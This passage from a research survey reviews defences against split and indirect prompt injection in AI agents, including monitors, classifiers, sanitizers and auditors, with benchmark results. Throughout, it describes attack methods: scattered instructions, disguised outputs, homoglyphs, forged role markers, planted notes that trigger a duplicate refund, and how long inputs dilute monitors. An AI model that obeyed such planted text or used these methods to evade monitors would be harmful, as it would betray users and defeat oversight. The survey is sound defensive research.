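2. It picks out seeds, the sentences whose suspicion scores are at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average for that text. It also includes any sentence that reads like a command. If nothing qualifies, it takes the most suspicious sentence anyway.
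3. It adds neighbouring sentences that also fit poorly with the request, and removes everything between the first and last sentence in the resulting group.
4. It builds a graph in which each sentence is a point and strong entailment links it to the sentence before or after. It then removes sentences that lie within two strong links of a seed.
5. It joins the remaining sentences in their original order and passes them to the agent's model.

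When Datta and colleagues removed only the seeds, one type of attack succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the complete method, which also removes the neighbours. A command often comes with supporting sentences that look harmless alone, and SONAR uses the links to remove those too.

They also compared SONAR with other defences, including PromptLocate, on four kinds of task from BIPIA. The figures are attack success rates:

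| Task | No defence | PromptLocate | SONAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 32.5% | 34.5% | 2.0% |
| Code | 83.0% | 59.5% | 15.0% |
| Answering questions | 26.5% | 15.0% | 2.0% |
| Summarizing | 32.0% | 18.5% | 0.0% |

Datta and colleagues attribute PromptLocate's poor results to its detector's training data, which they believe was too similar to a different benchmark. Jia and colleagues describe that data as distinct from their benchmarks, so the explanation is uncertain. SONAR is weakest on code, which doesn't divide neatly into sentences.

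SONAR always removes at least one sentence, even from a text with no attack in it. On harmless inputs, this lowered the model's score on the user's task by about four percentage points. But SONAR is fast, taking between 0.04 and 0.33 seconds per text, because its small model only scores sentences and doesn't generate any.

Datata and colleagues tested split instructions by breaking up the attacker's command and interleaving the parts with sentences that fitted the user's task. Depending on the attack type, between none and two of the 208 attempts succeeded. But the results table has no figure for an undefended model, and breaking up a command may stop it from working with or without SONAR. The quality score for the user's task also fell, from at least 0.82 under the ordinary attacks to between 0.67 and 0.69. Datta and colleagues blame the attack's repetitive filler.

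The result gives little evidence about pieces that lie far apart. In the timed attacks, the outside text averaged between three and ten sentences, so nearly every sentence was close to every other. The graph links only adjacent sentences, and SONAR must start from a seed that looks suspicious by itself. If every piece sounds like an ordinary fact, SONAR has no good basis for choosing any of them. If two distant pieces do look suspicious, it removes everything between them, which in a long report could be most of the text.

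Short texts may also make SONAR look more effective than it is. In a text of three sentences or fewer, no score can be 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so unless a sentence reads like a command, SONAR removes the most suspicious one. That makes a one-sentence attack easy to stop. It may also help explain why changing the threshold made no difference in Datta and colleagues' tests, although they think the reason is that injected sentences score so differently from harmless ones.

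### Reading the reply as well as the prompt

A monitor can also check the model's output after the model has put the pieces together. Anthropic's exchange classifiers score the model's reply in the context of the prompt. They guard against misuse by users, especially attempts to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They don't guard against instructions planted by outsiders, but some of those users split their requests into pieces, so the results are still relevant to indirect injection.

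*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in the company's earlier system, which had separate classifiers for the prompt and the reply. Testers scattered a harmful request through a longer, harmless-looking text and had the model reconstruct it. The input classifier missed the request even though it received the whole prompt. Testers also got the model to disguise its answers in ways that were hard to interpret without the prompt, which the output classifier didn't have.

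An exchange classifier reads the prompt and keeps scoring the exchange as the model writes its reply. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a scattered request often becomes detectable once the reply begins, because the model reassembles it there in a form the classifier has learned to block. As with inspection on the destination machine in a network, the monitor doesn't have to infer how the pieces fit together.

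Anthropic paid testers to look for attacks that worked across eight questions about these weapons. A vulnerability counted as serious if one attack got answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The table includes two later systems that cut the cost:

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Test queries | Rate per 100,000 queries | Relative computing cost |
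|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 150% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 28% |
| Probe with exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 3.5% |

The first two rows suggest that the exchange classifier halved the number of vulnerabilities found per query, but the counts are very small. At the earlier system's rate, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries instead of two. If the two systems were equally vulnerable and the queries were independent, a result at least this favourable to the new system would occur about a quarter of the time. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and under the same assumptions a result at least that favourable would occur less than one time in twenty. However, the bounties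 and questions changed between tests, and the queries aren't independent because testers refine their attacks as they go.

The comparison also calls for caution because the earlier system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this made much difference. The company used its existing input classifier as the exchange classifier without special training, which suggests that the wider view caused the improvement. But that classifier was also larger than the one that had previously read the replies. The counts also include every kind of attack, so they don't show how many split requests the change would have stopped.

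This kind of monitor may have less evidence when an agent obeys a split injection. A user who wants technical instructions needs a long reply, and that reply is evidence. An agent might act on the injection with a single tool call that looks routine, without writing out the reassembled instruction.

### Cutting the cost of a wide view

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the earlier system because a larger model processed every reply. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this with a cascade, in which a small classifier reads every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a larger one. The cascade works even if the small classifier raises many false alarms, since a flag leads to a second check and not a refusal. The new system used less than a fifth as much compute as the exchange classifier, although more than half of that saving came from a newer, more efficient second-stage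 model.

They then replaced the first stage with a linear probe. The guarded model calculates internal numbers called activations as it processes text, and the probe takes a weighted sum of them to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. The model has to calculate the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The researchers trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 consecutive tokens, and in use it relies on a running average, to keep one odd word from setting off an alarm.

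In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the complete system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. On about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, the probe and the outside classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone.

A probe may have another advantage for split instructions because it uses the guarded model's own internal processing. An outside classifier may interpret the text differently from the guarded model, much as a network detector can reassemble packets differently from their destination. A probe could still miss a planted instruction, and Cunningham and colleagues tested theirs only on requests related to weapons.

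### What splitting costs the attacker

Splitting a request can make the model worse at answering it. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 difficult multiple-choice science questions, and it answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally. Under two attacks that scattered each question and made the model disguise its answers, accuracy fell to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. The lower score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

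Both attacks scattered the question and disguised the answer, so the test doesn't show how much of the loss came from splitting alone. The difference between the attacks suggests that attackers can probably find methods that do less damage, which is why Cunningham and colleagues regard the attacks as a concern.

The loss probably protects an agent less than it protects a chatbot with dangerous knowledge. A model has to reason well over a long answer to give someone detailed weapons information, but a weakened model may still understand the one short instruction needed to make an agent forward a file.

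### Long inputs weaken the monitor

Many injection detectors can't read a long text all at once. Of the 14 whose input limits Liu lists, ten accept only 512 tokens, one accepts 1,024, and three accept 2,048. When a developer hadn't specified a way to divide longer texts, Liu cut them off at the limit, so the detector never processed the rest.

Monitors that accept longer inputs often become less accurate as the input grows. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed harmful passages in neutral encyclopedia text and tested 15 guardrails, counting different settings of the same model separately. These guardrails look for harmful content in general, not for injections. On average, they caught 76% of the harmful passages when the complete text was 256 words long, but only 25% at 32,768 words. One guardrail's detection rate fell from 86% to almost zero, while the most robust guardrail's rate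 fell from 84% to 69%.

Most of this decline came from dilution, meaning that the harmful passage made up a smaller share of the text. To separate dilution from length, Chen and colleagues filled the same space with repeated copies of the harmful passage. Average detection then fell from 85% to 67.5%, a loss of 18 percentage points instead of 51. They also found that as harmless text increased, the guardrails' attention to the harmful passage decreased. (Attention is the mechanism by which a language model weighs some words more heavily than others.)

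Their most effective remedy was to make the window smaller again by cutting the text into chunks of 64 to 512 words. They ran the guardrail on each chunk and treated the whole text as harmful if the guardrail flagged any of them. For the longest texts, this raised the average F1 score of six guardrails from about 40 to 79. F1 is scored out of 100 and falls when a guardrail misses harmful texts or raises false alarms.

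However, small chunks also separate the pieces of a split instruction. Chen and colleagues built their main benchmark from complete passages, so it doesn't measure the effect of this separation. An operator could scan both the chunks and the whole text, but dilution would still weaken the whole-text scan.

Chen and colleagues also tried a remedy that processes the whole text at once. They identified the small parts of each guardrail that respond most strongly to harmful passages, and adjusted them to put even more weight on the text they already weighted most heavily. This raised F1 by about 12 points on the main benchmark, compared with 17 for chunking, and required little extra computation. It might suit split instructions better than chunking does, but nobody has shown that these parts respond to pieces that look harmless.

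Scanning a long text through small windows also raises more false alarms, since each window is another chance for one. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes an injection detector that slides a short window along a text and keeps the highest score. Its AUROC fell only from 1.0000 to 0.9978 as texts grew from 20 to 2,000 words, but with a fixed threshold, it flagged every harmless text of 2,000 words. An operator could correct for this by raising the threshold for longer texts, but wouldn't see the need to from the AUROC alone.

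The same trade-off appeared when Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LongPIBench*, tested nine injection detectors on research papers, résumés, code changes and email threads, many of them thousands of tokens long. Here are the ranges for four of the detectors:

| Detector | Attacked documents missed | Clean documents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 0–14% | 54–100% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0–5% | 41–95% |
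| Prompt Guard (original) | 37–98% | 0–4% |
| PIShield | 13–85% | 0% |

Cutting the documents into smaller segments generally reduced misses but increased false alarms. No segment size gave any of the nine a good balance between the two.

PromptLocate also did much worse on long documents. Liu and colleagues planted an instruction in research papers to get a better review, then used PromptLocate to remove it. The attack still succeeded 13% of the time when the input was only the abstract, 19% with two more sections, and 45% with the full paper. The 45% may be a mistake, because it matches the average for all four types of document, and another table gives 56% for papers alone. Both figures are far higher than the 13% for abstracts. All four researchers had also worked on PromptLocate, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

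DataSentinel ran first and flagged every attacked paper, so the failures came from PromptLocate, which had to find and remove the instruction. Each instruction was complete and in one place. Nobody has published a comparable test of PromptLocate with the pieces of an instruction spread across a long document.

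## Can an agent's inputs be normalized as network traffic was?

An agent's inputs can be normalized only in part. Software can convert text to one standard set of characters and reduce many tool outputs to a few fixed fields. But nothing can force a passage of prose to have a single meaning, and an agent joins the pieces of a split instruction by their meaning. Defences that delete or rewrite suspicious text stop nearly all injections that arrive whole in standard benchmarks, though they make the agent somewhat worse at its ordinary work. Researchers have rarely tested these defences on split injections. Network defenders also matched the monitor to the machine it protected. Some recent monitors do this for agents by reading the agent's internal signals, though these signals may show that an injection is present without showing that it has taken control.

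### Packet fragments and pieces of text compared

| | Packet fragments | Pieces of text |
|---|---|---|
| Which ones belong together | Four header values identify them | Nothing marks them, so the reader has to infer it |
| Their order | Each fragment carries an offset | A piece may carry no position at all |
| Whether any are missing | A flag shows that more fragments follow | Nothing shows that a set is incomplete |
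| How to join them | A published standard, with gaps where data conflict | No standard, and the result depends on the model and the task |
| What joining produces | The exact packet that the sender split | An interpretation, which may match no text that the attacker wrote |
| Conflicts in innocent input | A correct sender doesn't produce them | Ordinary documents often contradict one another |

The first two rows make a large practical difference. Suppose an agent has read 50 tool outputs, and an attacker wrote three of them. Without labels that identify the three and their order, a text monitor could try every ordered set of three outputs. There are 19,600 ways to choose three and six ways to order each choice, so the monitor would have 117,600 combined texts to score. With a false positive rate of 1%, it would raise more than 1,000 false alarms on a harmless task with 50 outputs.

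Models can also be less predictable than operating systems. An operating system resolves a given overlap by a rule, so a detector can learn the rule. Some of the models that Hu and Wang tested carried out the same attack in some runs but not in others, so a profile of such a model could give only the probability that it would carry out an attack.

Designers of a network detector also know what form the text should take after reassembly, because the destination reads a stream of bytes. For agents, Hu and Wang think the main open problem is finding the form in which the harm becomes visible, especially when the harm doesn't involve code.

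### Which lessons carry over

One lesson that still applies is to give the monitor and the receiver the same cleaned copy, as the 2001 normalizer did. If a text filter cleans only its own copy and the agent reads the original, an attacker can exploit the difference.

Handley and colleagues removed ambiguity from network traffic without waiting for a known attack, and that approach also still makes sense for agents. A developer can do something similar by discarding every part of a tool output that the task doesn't need, whether or not it looks suspicious.

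The normalizer's field-by-field design doesn't work for prose, which has no list of fields. A text filter also can't resolve conflicts by keeping whatever arrived first. If two emails give different meeting times, the later one is probably a correction, so a filter that kept the earlier one would probably give people the wrong time.

### Standard characters

The Unicode standard assigns each character a number called a code point, and the same visible text can often be encoded in several ways. *Stringalign* (2026) gives the example of Å, which can be one code point or an A followed by a separate code point for the ring. Unicode defines four normalization forms, and each converts such variants to a single encoding. Two of them also turn stylized characters, such as a Gothic T, into plain letters.

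None of the four merges homoglyphs, which *Data interference* (2025) describes as characters that look the same but have different code points. The Latin A and the Cyrillic А are an example. A filter searching for a Latin word will miss a copy with one Cyrillic letter, although a language model may still understand it. A normalizer therefore needs a separate table of lookalikes.

*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which concerns the detection of AI-written text, describes a full cleaning sequence:

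1. Replace lookalike letters, using a table that covers Cyrillic, Greek and stylized Latin characters.
2. Convert curly quotes, dashes and fractions to plain characters.
3. Separate accents from their letters and remove them.
4. Remove invisible formatting characters.
5. Collapse repeated spaces.

Running the sequence a second time changes nothing, so every text has one final form. The developers train the detector on raw text and clean text only when the detector is in use, because cleaning the training data removed the disguised examples that the detector needed to learn from.

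These steps lose information. Accents distinguish words in many languages, a lookalike table can corrupt genuine Russian or Greek text, and some scripts need invisible characters to display correctly. An agent that copies a name or file path from the cleaned text may get it wrong. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends logging whatever the normalizer removes and raising an alert if the raw text contained control characters that the cleaned text lacks. It also recommends testing that the safety filter and the production model handle Unicode the same way, a simple case of matching the monitor to the receiver.

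Chat models have one feature that resembles a packet header, the reserved tokens that mark where the system's, the user's and the tools' text begins. Outside text that spells out such a marker may be converted into the real token. The defence in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) prevents this by the way it encodes untrusted text. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, it cut attack success against Llama-3.1 from 22.5% to 6.7%, while task completion under attack fell from 26.6% to 24.0%. Whether a marker is genuine has one right answer, and the software that builds the model's context can enforce it.

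*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a paper on payments made by AI agents, comes closest to testing split input. Its input scanner caught seven of ten kinds of disguise without further work, including lookalikes and invisible characters. It missed two encodings and only partly caught identifiers split across several fields, for which the paper suggests "fragment reassembly". That may well work for identifiers, whose parts join into a fixed string, but the parts of a prose instruction don't have to form one.

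### What people see and what models read

Normalization also has to determine which words the model receives. In a PDF, the page a person sees and the text software extracts come from different parts of the file, and the PDF standard doesn't require them to agree. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) describes 25 kinds of mismatch between the two and reports tests of 16 PDF-processing systems and seven commercial AI services. Each kind affected at least one of the processing systems, and each service was exposed to 12 to 21 kinds. Exposure depended mainly on the software that prepared the text, and less on the model that read it.

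Some mismatches change only the order of the text. On a two-column page, one program may read across both columns while another reads down each column. The extraction software can therefore rearrange the pieces of an instruction before the model reads them.

Filters that look for hidden text can't catch every mismatch, because some involve no hidden text. A system can instead convert each page to an image and read the words from it, so that the model gets what a person would see. One commercial service seemed to do this for short documents but to switch to text extraction for longer ones. Liu and Ming suggest comparing the text read from the image with the extracted text as a longer-term defence. They planted false claims in their test documents and left open whether a model would obey planted instructions, so their results don't show how well split instructions would work. Even if the text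 matched the page perfectly, the agent would still have to interpret it.

### Parsing tool outputs into fixed fields

Tools often return more than an agent needs. An agent looking up a colleague's email address may also receive a phone number, a description and some comments, any of which could contain an injection. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, remove this surplus in three steps:

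1. When the agent decides to call a tool, a language model states what data it expects, in what format and within what limits. An age, for instance, should lie between 0 and 120.
2. After the tool returns its output, the model extracts only the data that meet this description.
3. The agent receives the extracted data and never reads the rest.

This is the closest text equivalent of the network normalizer, because a date or an email address is hard to read in more than one way. A piece of an instruction in the comments field is removed even if it looks harmless, so making each piece look harmless doesn't help the attacker there. Munirathinam describes a more extreme design, DualView, in which the agent receives symbols in place of the outside text.

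Parsing can't help when the agent needs the full text, for example to summarize an email. For these cases, Yu and colleagues add a module called CheckTool, which gives the text to a language model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If the model does, CheckTool either rejects the text or has the model remove the words that prompted the call. Otherwise, the text goes through.

They tested the combination on AgentDojo with three models. These are the results under the strongest of their three attacks, with parsing first and CheckTool second:

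| Model | Harmless tasks completed, no defence | Harmless tasks completed, with defence | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 62% | 48% | 26% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 49% | 29% | 22% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84% | 45% | 30% | 0.1% |

The protection is excellent, but few users would accept an agent that fails at more than half its tasks. With Qwen3-32B, the agent completed 64% of tasks with parsing alone and 42% with CheckTool alone. Yu and colleagues found that stronger reasoning helped the model parse accurately but made CheckTool more likely to mistake ordinary data for an attack. As models improve, parsing may therefore cause fewer task failures, but CheckTool may not.

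A false value in the correct format also gets through. In one example, a user asks the agent to pay a doctor, and a lookup returns an attacker's email address as the doctor's. The address is valid, and the agent calls only the tools that the task requires.

The tests didn't include split instructions. CheckTool examines each output separately, so a piece that doesn't prompt a tool call by itself would presumably pass. A variant of the parser reads the whole conversation. With it, Qwen3-32B completed 72% of harmless tasks, up from 64%, but Llama completed 26%, down from 38%, perhaps because the weaker model handled the extra text poorly.

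### Deleting suspicious text

A defence can remove only the injected words from a tool output. *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to do this. One cuts the document into segments and deletes those that contain injected instructions, so it shares the weakness of segment-level filters. The other trains a model to pick out the injected words.

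PromptArmor also picks out the injected words, but it uses an ordinary language model without special training. This guardrail model decides whether a tool output contains an injection and, if so, copies out the injected text. Because the copy may differ slightly from the original in spacing or punctuation, the software searches the tool output for the same words in the same order, allowing any characters between them, and deletes what it finds.

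The results depend heavily on the guardrail model. On AgentDojo, *PromptArmor* found that GPT-4.1 missed 0.13% of contaminated outputs and flagged 0.56% of clean ones, and none of the attacks succeeded. GPT-3.5 missed 60% of contaminated outputs. Adding a definition of prompt injection to its instructions reduced that to 16% but raised its false positive rate from almost zero to 11%. The smallest model tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, either flagged most clean outputs or missed most attacks, depending on whether it reasoned before answering, while one with 32 billion parameters made almost no mistakes.

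The researchers didn't test PromptArmor on split instructions, but its method suggests two problems. It examines each tool output separately, so it can't connect pieces in different outputs. Also, if two pieces are at opposite ends of one document and the guardrail copies them out as a single instruction, the loose search could match everything from the first piece to the second. The software would then delete all the harmless text in between.

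### Rewriting the whole output

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested two "firewalls" between an agent and its tools. One, the Sanitizer, is a language model that receives the user's request, the details of the tool call and the tool's output. It writes a new version of the output without anything that looks like an injection, and the agent reads only that version. The other, the Minimizer, works in the opposite direction and removes private information that a tool doesn't need from the agent's calls. These are their results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o:

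| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 50% | 58% |
| Minimizer | 70% | 50% | 18% |
| Sanitizer | 74% | 69% | 0% |
| Both | 58% | 59% | 0% |

How much the Sanitizer hurts the agent's performance is uncertain, because the figures of 83% and 74% each have a margin of error of five to six points. The researchers examined nine tasks on which the agent did worse with the Sanitizer in at least two of three runs. In two of them, the Sanitizer had removed something the agent needed. In the other seven, the agent had the information it needed but still made a mistake.

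Bhagwatkar and colleagues take the zero in the last column mainly as evidence that the benchmark is too easy, because many of its attacks use fixed phrases and tags that a language model easily recognizes. They built a harder three-stage test, which starts with the existing attacks, moves on to injections disguised as trustworthy background data, and ends with a language model revising failed attempts. On AgentDojo's workplace-messaging tasks, these attacks succeeded 30% of the time against the Sanitizer and 75.5% against PromptArmor. PromptArmor's developers had also tested it against attacks adapted to it, using an automated search for better wording, and measured a success rate of 0.34%. The two tests covered different tasks, but such a large gap suggests that the choice of attacker matters more than the benchmark.

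The researchers think the Sanitizer did better because it writes a new text and doesn't have to find the exact words to delete. Rewriting might also disrupt some split instructions. If the pieces have to join into working code, rewording even one of them could break it. Pieces in plain language would probably survive, since they read like ordinary facts and a faithful rewrite would keep their meaning. Bhagwatkar and colleagues didn't test either case.

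*SPILLWAY* (2026) rewrites tool outputs by fixed rules, without calling a language model. It replaces forged conversation markers, text that addresses the agent about its task, and claims that a payee's account details have changed. The last rule deals with one form of the false-value problem that Yu and colleagues left open. Another rule matches the benchmark's exact injection template, so good results on that benchmark would be weak evidence of how well *SPILLWAY* handles other attacks.

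Researchers also need to measure what such defences remove from legitimate text. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) uses retention, the share of the clean text's characters that remain after filtering. Retention shows whether a filter deletes too much overall, but a filter could keep 99% of an invoice and still remove the account number.

### Matching the monitor to the agent

Active mapping let a network detector predict how each machine would interpret its traffic. An operator who runs the agent's model can observe the model directly instead of predicting its behavior. CheckTool does this crudely by giving a model the text and seeing what it does. *What Guides the Agent?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) introduced AttnLocate, which examines the agent's attention when it proposes a tool call.

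The method has four steps:

1. AttnLocate collects the attention weights that connect the words of the proposed tool call to the outside text in the agent's context. It averages them over the model's parallel attention units, called heads, and gives the most weight to layers about two-thirds of the way through the model.
2. For each token of the outside text, it summarizes how strongly the tool call drew on that token.
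3. A small neural network looks for a continuous stretch of text that guided the call. It returns the start and end of the stretch, or reports that there isn't one.
4. AttnLocate identifies the source of the stretch and flags the call if that source lacks the authority for it.

The last step relies on knowing where the text came from. The operator decides how much authority each source has, so a sentence that is legitimate in the user's message can be grounds for an alarm in a web page.

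Gao and colleagues tested this on ten model configurations, with injections in tool descriptions and tool outputs. On average, AttnLocate had an AUROC of 0.956 and caught 93.4% of successful attacks, with a false positive rate of 6.7%. If that rate applied to ordinary tool calls and the errors were independent, a harmless task with ten calls would have a 50% chance of at least one false alarm. Detection fell from 97% in contexts of up to 256 tokens to 86% in contexts above 2,048 tokens, which is still short for an agent that reads long documents.

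AttnLocate needs access to the model's attention weights, so it suits companies that host their own models but not customers who use a model through an outside service. The researchers trained a separate version for each model in the main tests, but a version trained on one model still worked on others, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.92.

AttnLocate was not tested on split instructions, and it returns only one continuous stretch of text. It could still block a split attack, because finding one piece from an unauthorized source is enough to flag the call. But the agent's attention might be spread thinly over several pieces, with no clear peak. AttnLocate also ignores the reasoning the model writes before a tool call. If the agent joins the pieces in that reasoning, the call may draw on the reasoning and hardly at all on the outside text. With whole instructions, reasoning did not make AttnLocate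 less accurate, and on the Qwen3 models it located the instructions slightly better when the models reasoned first.

### Detecting an injection and detecting control

Internal signals can mean different things. In October 2026, Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five ways of reading them on two openly available models. They used 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs for each model, and separated the attacks that the model obeyed from those it didn't. The table gives the AUROC for obeyed attacks first and for failed attacks second:

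| Method | What it reads | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Signs of an injection at the end of the prompt | 0.64 / 0.90 | 0.82 / 0.98 |
| J-lens | Attack-related concepts that the model could put into words | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.52 / 0.79 |
| Attention Tracker | Attention moving away from the user's request | 0.95 / 0.69 | 0.89 / 0.64 |
| Role Confusion | Outside text that the model represents like a system instruction | 0.82 / 0.63 | 0.80 / 0.76 |
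| Exposure probe | Signs of an injection just before the reply | 0.87 / 0.81 | 0.86 / 0.62 |

PIShield and J-lens detected failed attacks better than successful ones. A blatant injection gives a strong signal, but the model can also easily recognize and refuse it. A subtler one may give a weaker signal and influence the reply more. Such a monitor could therefore score well overall largely by catching attacks that would have done no harm.

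Other work supports the distinction. Gupta and Tembey cite a study called BASIS, in which a probe trained to detect injections had an AUROC of 1.000 on that task, but its score predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of 0.707. A probe trained directly on success reached 0.953. In another study they cite, Qwen3-8B explicitly noted the risk in 47% of the flagged cases and still took no defensive action.

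A presence detector has little to find when each piece of an instruction looks benign on its own. Methods like Attention Tracker and AttnLocate are more promising against split instructions because they look for signs of influence, which don't require the text to look suspicious, but nobody has published a test of them on such instructions. AttnLocate was not among the five methods in the comparison, though its developers trained it to find text that had guided a tool call.

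Gupta and Tembey used one prompt format and adapted some of the methods to fit it, so the table shouldn't serve as a ranking. Successful attacks may also differ in wording from failed ones. To get more successes, the researchers modified some failed attacks by adding text that presented the planted instruction as authoritative. These modified attacks made up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma, and a detector could have responded to the added text. On Qwen they made up only 7%, and each method still did better on the same kind of attack as it did on Gemma.

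## Can a monitor connect pieces that arrive in different calls or sessions?

A monitor can connect pieces that arrive in different calls or sessions if it keeps a record of earlier input, but its success depends on how much each piece reveals. In published tests within one conversation, a language model that re-reads the conversation so far has caught more than 90% of split requests. For attacks spread over many user accounts, a monitor that links accounts caught 66% to 87%, while one that read each account alone caught 55% to 75%. False alarms are a problem in both cases. None of these tests used an instruction that an outsider had planted in pieces over several sessions.

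### Re-reading the conversation at every step

Much of this research concerns misuse by the user rather than indirect injection. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. The monitor's job is much the same as with a planted split instruction, because in both cases it has to work out what the pieces add up to.

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Yueh-Han, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduces DecomposedHarm, a dataset of 4,634 tasks for studying such attacks. It includes agent tasks, questions and requests for images, and each task has a version divided into innocent-looking steps. Against GPT-4o, the divided versions succeeded 87% of the time on average.

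Their defence, a sequential monitor, is a small language model that runs outside the agent. After each request, it reads all the user's requests so far and estimates the probability that they serve a harmful goal. If the estimate passes a threshold, it stops the conversation. With a carefully written prompt, the monitor had a defence success rate of 93%. It outperformed Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, and o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, while cutting costs by 90% and delay by 50%. It also remained effective when attackers mixed in many random tasks. Yueh-Han and colleagues concluded that guarding against these attacks is "surprisingly easy".

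However, their scoring gave full credit for any flag up to the request that made the harmful goal achievable, even a flag on the first request, when there may have been little evidence of harm.

### Harmless requests in between

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, turned 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks from DecomposedHarm into complete agent runs. The language model Gemma 4 wrote the agent's messages and the tool outputs. They also made a harder version by inserting a harmless request into about half of the gaps between the harmful ones, so that a monitor could no longer rely on related pieces being adjacent.

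The timing score is stricter. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside a harmful run's "harm window", which starts when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when it carries out the overall goal.

The table shows results with Gemma 4 as the monitor, at thresholds that flagged at most 10% of harmless runs. The split requests combine the original and harder versions. The injections are whole instructions from AgentDojo. A dash means no threshold kept false alarms at or below 10%.

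| What the monitor reads and judges | Split requests: AUROC | Split requests: caught | Split requests: first flag in window | Injections: AUROC | Injections: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 0.904 | 78% | 33% | 0.921 | 82% |
| Whole conversation, for its overall purpose | 0.960 | 96% | 17% | 0.521 | – |
| User requests and tool outputs, with Yueh-Han and colleagues' basic prompt | 0.945 | 94% | 14% | 0.511 | – |
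| Whole conversation, for the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% | 0.985 | 99.7% |
| Suspicious quotes picked out of the conversation | 0.953 | 93% | 50% | 0.990 | 99.5% |

The harder version lowered the share of attacks caught by only one to five percentage points, so these monitors can handle some harmless requests between the pieces of an attack.

But the attacks were not very well hidden. A monitor that read only the agent's current message still caught 78% of them, so in most runs the agent at some point did something that looked harmful by itself. In one run, for example, it emailed stolen passwords to the attacker. These results therefore provide little evidence about attacks whose pieces each look harmless on their own, the case in which Hu and Wang's detectors failed.

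The timing scores make the monitors look worse than they are, because nearly all the mistimed flags came too early. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags and found that 18 fell on preparation, such as drafting a phishing email, and two on steps that were already harmful. Most operators would want those 20 flags. The remaining one had no good reason behind it.

The AUROCs on injections were low because every run in that test contained an injection, including the harmless runs, in which the agent ignored it. A monitor that judges the content of the conversation responds to the injected text in both harmful and harmless runs. Asking the monitor to judge the agent's latest action instead raised its AUROC from 0.521 to 0.985.

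False alarms are a more serious weakness. Few services could accept stopping 10% of harmless runs, yet at a limit of 2%, five of the six main combinations of monitor and test on Gemma had no usable threshold, because the monitors gave their highest score to too many harmless runs. With most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged between 28% and 48% of the runs in which the agent refused at the first harmful step, because of what had happened earlier.

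Re-reading also takes more compute, since the monitor processes the early messages again at every step. Asking the monitor to reason step by step didn't reliably help. With another model, Qwen3.6, it made the monitor produce 38 to 113 times as much output and slightly lowered its AUROC.

### Checking an action just before it takes effect

An agent may read an injection early in a long run and act on it much later. *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls an injection staged if it works through at least two connected steps while the agent continues its ordinary task. In one example, an agent processing refunds for a shop read a planted note claiming that an earlier refund had never reached the customer. The agent checked the details against genuine records, treated the note as true and paid out another $3,612.59.

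The study tests delayed effects more than splitting, because its definition excludes attacks that only break one instruction into fragments. But a monitor needs a view of the whole run to catch either kind of attack.

The researchers collected 479 successful attacks on two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and paired each with a harmless run of the same task. They took 3,112 boundary actions from these runs, which are messages or tool calls that are about to affect another system, make a lasting change or deliver a result. Reading a file doesn't count. They labelled 1,140 of the boundary actions as ones an auditor should block.

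Their own auditor, Path-Aligned Attribution (PAA), receives the user's task, the run so far and the pending action. It works in three stages:

1. It lists every source of text in the run and identifies what the user's task authorizes.
2. It divides the pending action into parts, such as the recipient and the amount. For each part, a language model identifies which text supplied the value and which text influenced the decision.
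3. It examines the parts that depend on text an attacker could have written. It blocks the action if the task doesn't justify that influence, the effect is material, and the text either steered the agent without authority or conflicts with other evidence in the run.

Ordinary software checks that the quotations the model cites really appear in the run. The table compares PAA with an earlier auditor, ARGUS, which requires trusted support for each action:

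| Auditor and its language model | Claude Code: harmful actions blocked | Claude Code: other actions blocked | Codex: harmful actions blocked | Codex: other actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAA, Claude Sonnet 5 | 86% | 6% | 86% | 8% |
| PAA, GPT-5.5 | 89% | 22% | 68% | 14% |
| ARGUS, Claude Sonnet 5 | 44% | 33% | 47% | 16% |
| ARGUS, GPT-5.5 | 53% | 43% | 55% | 31% |

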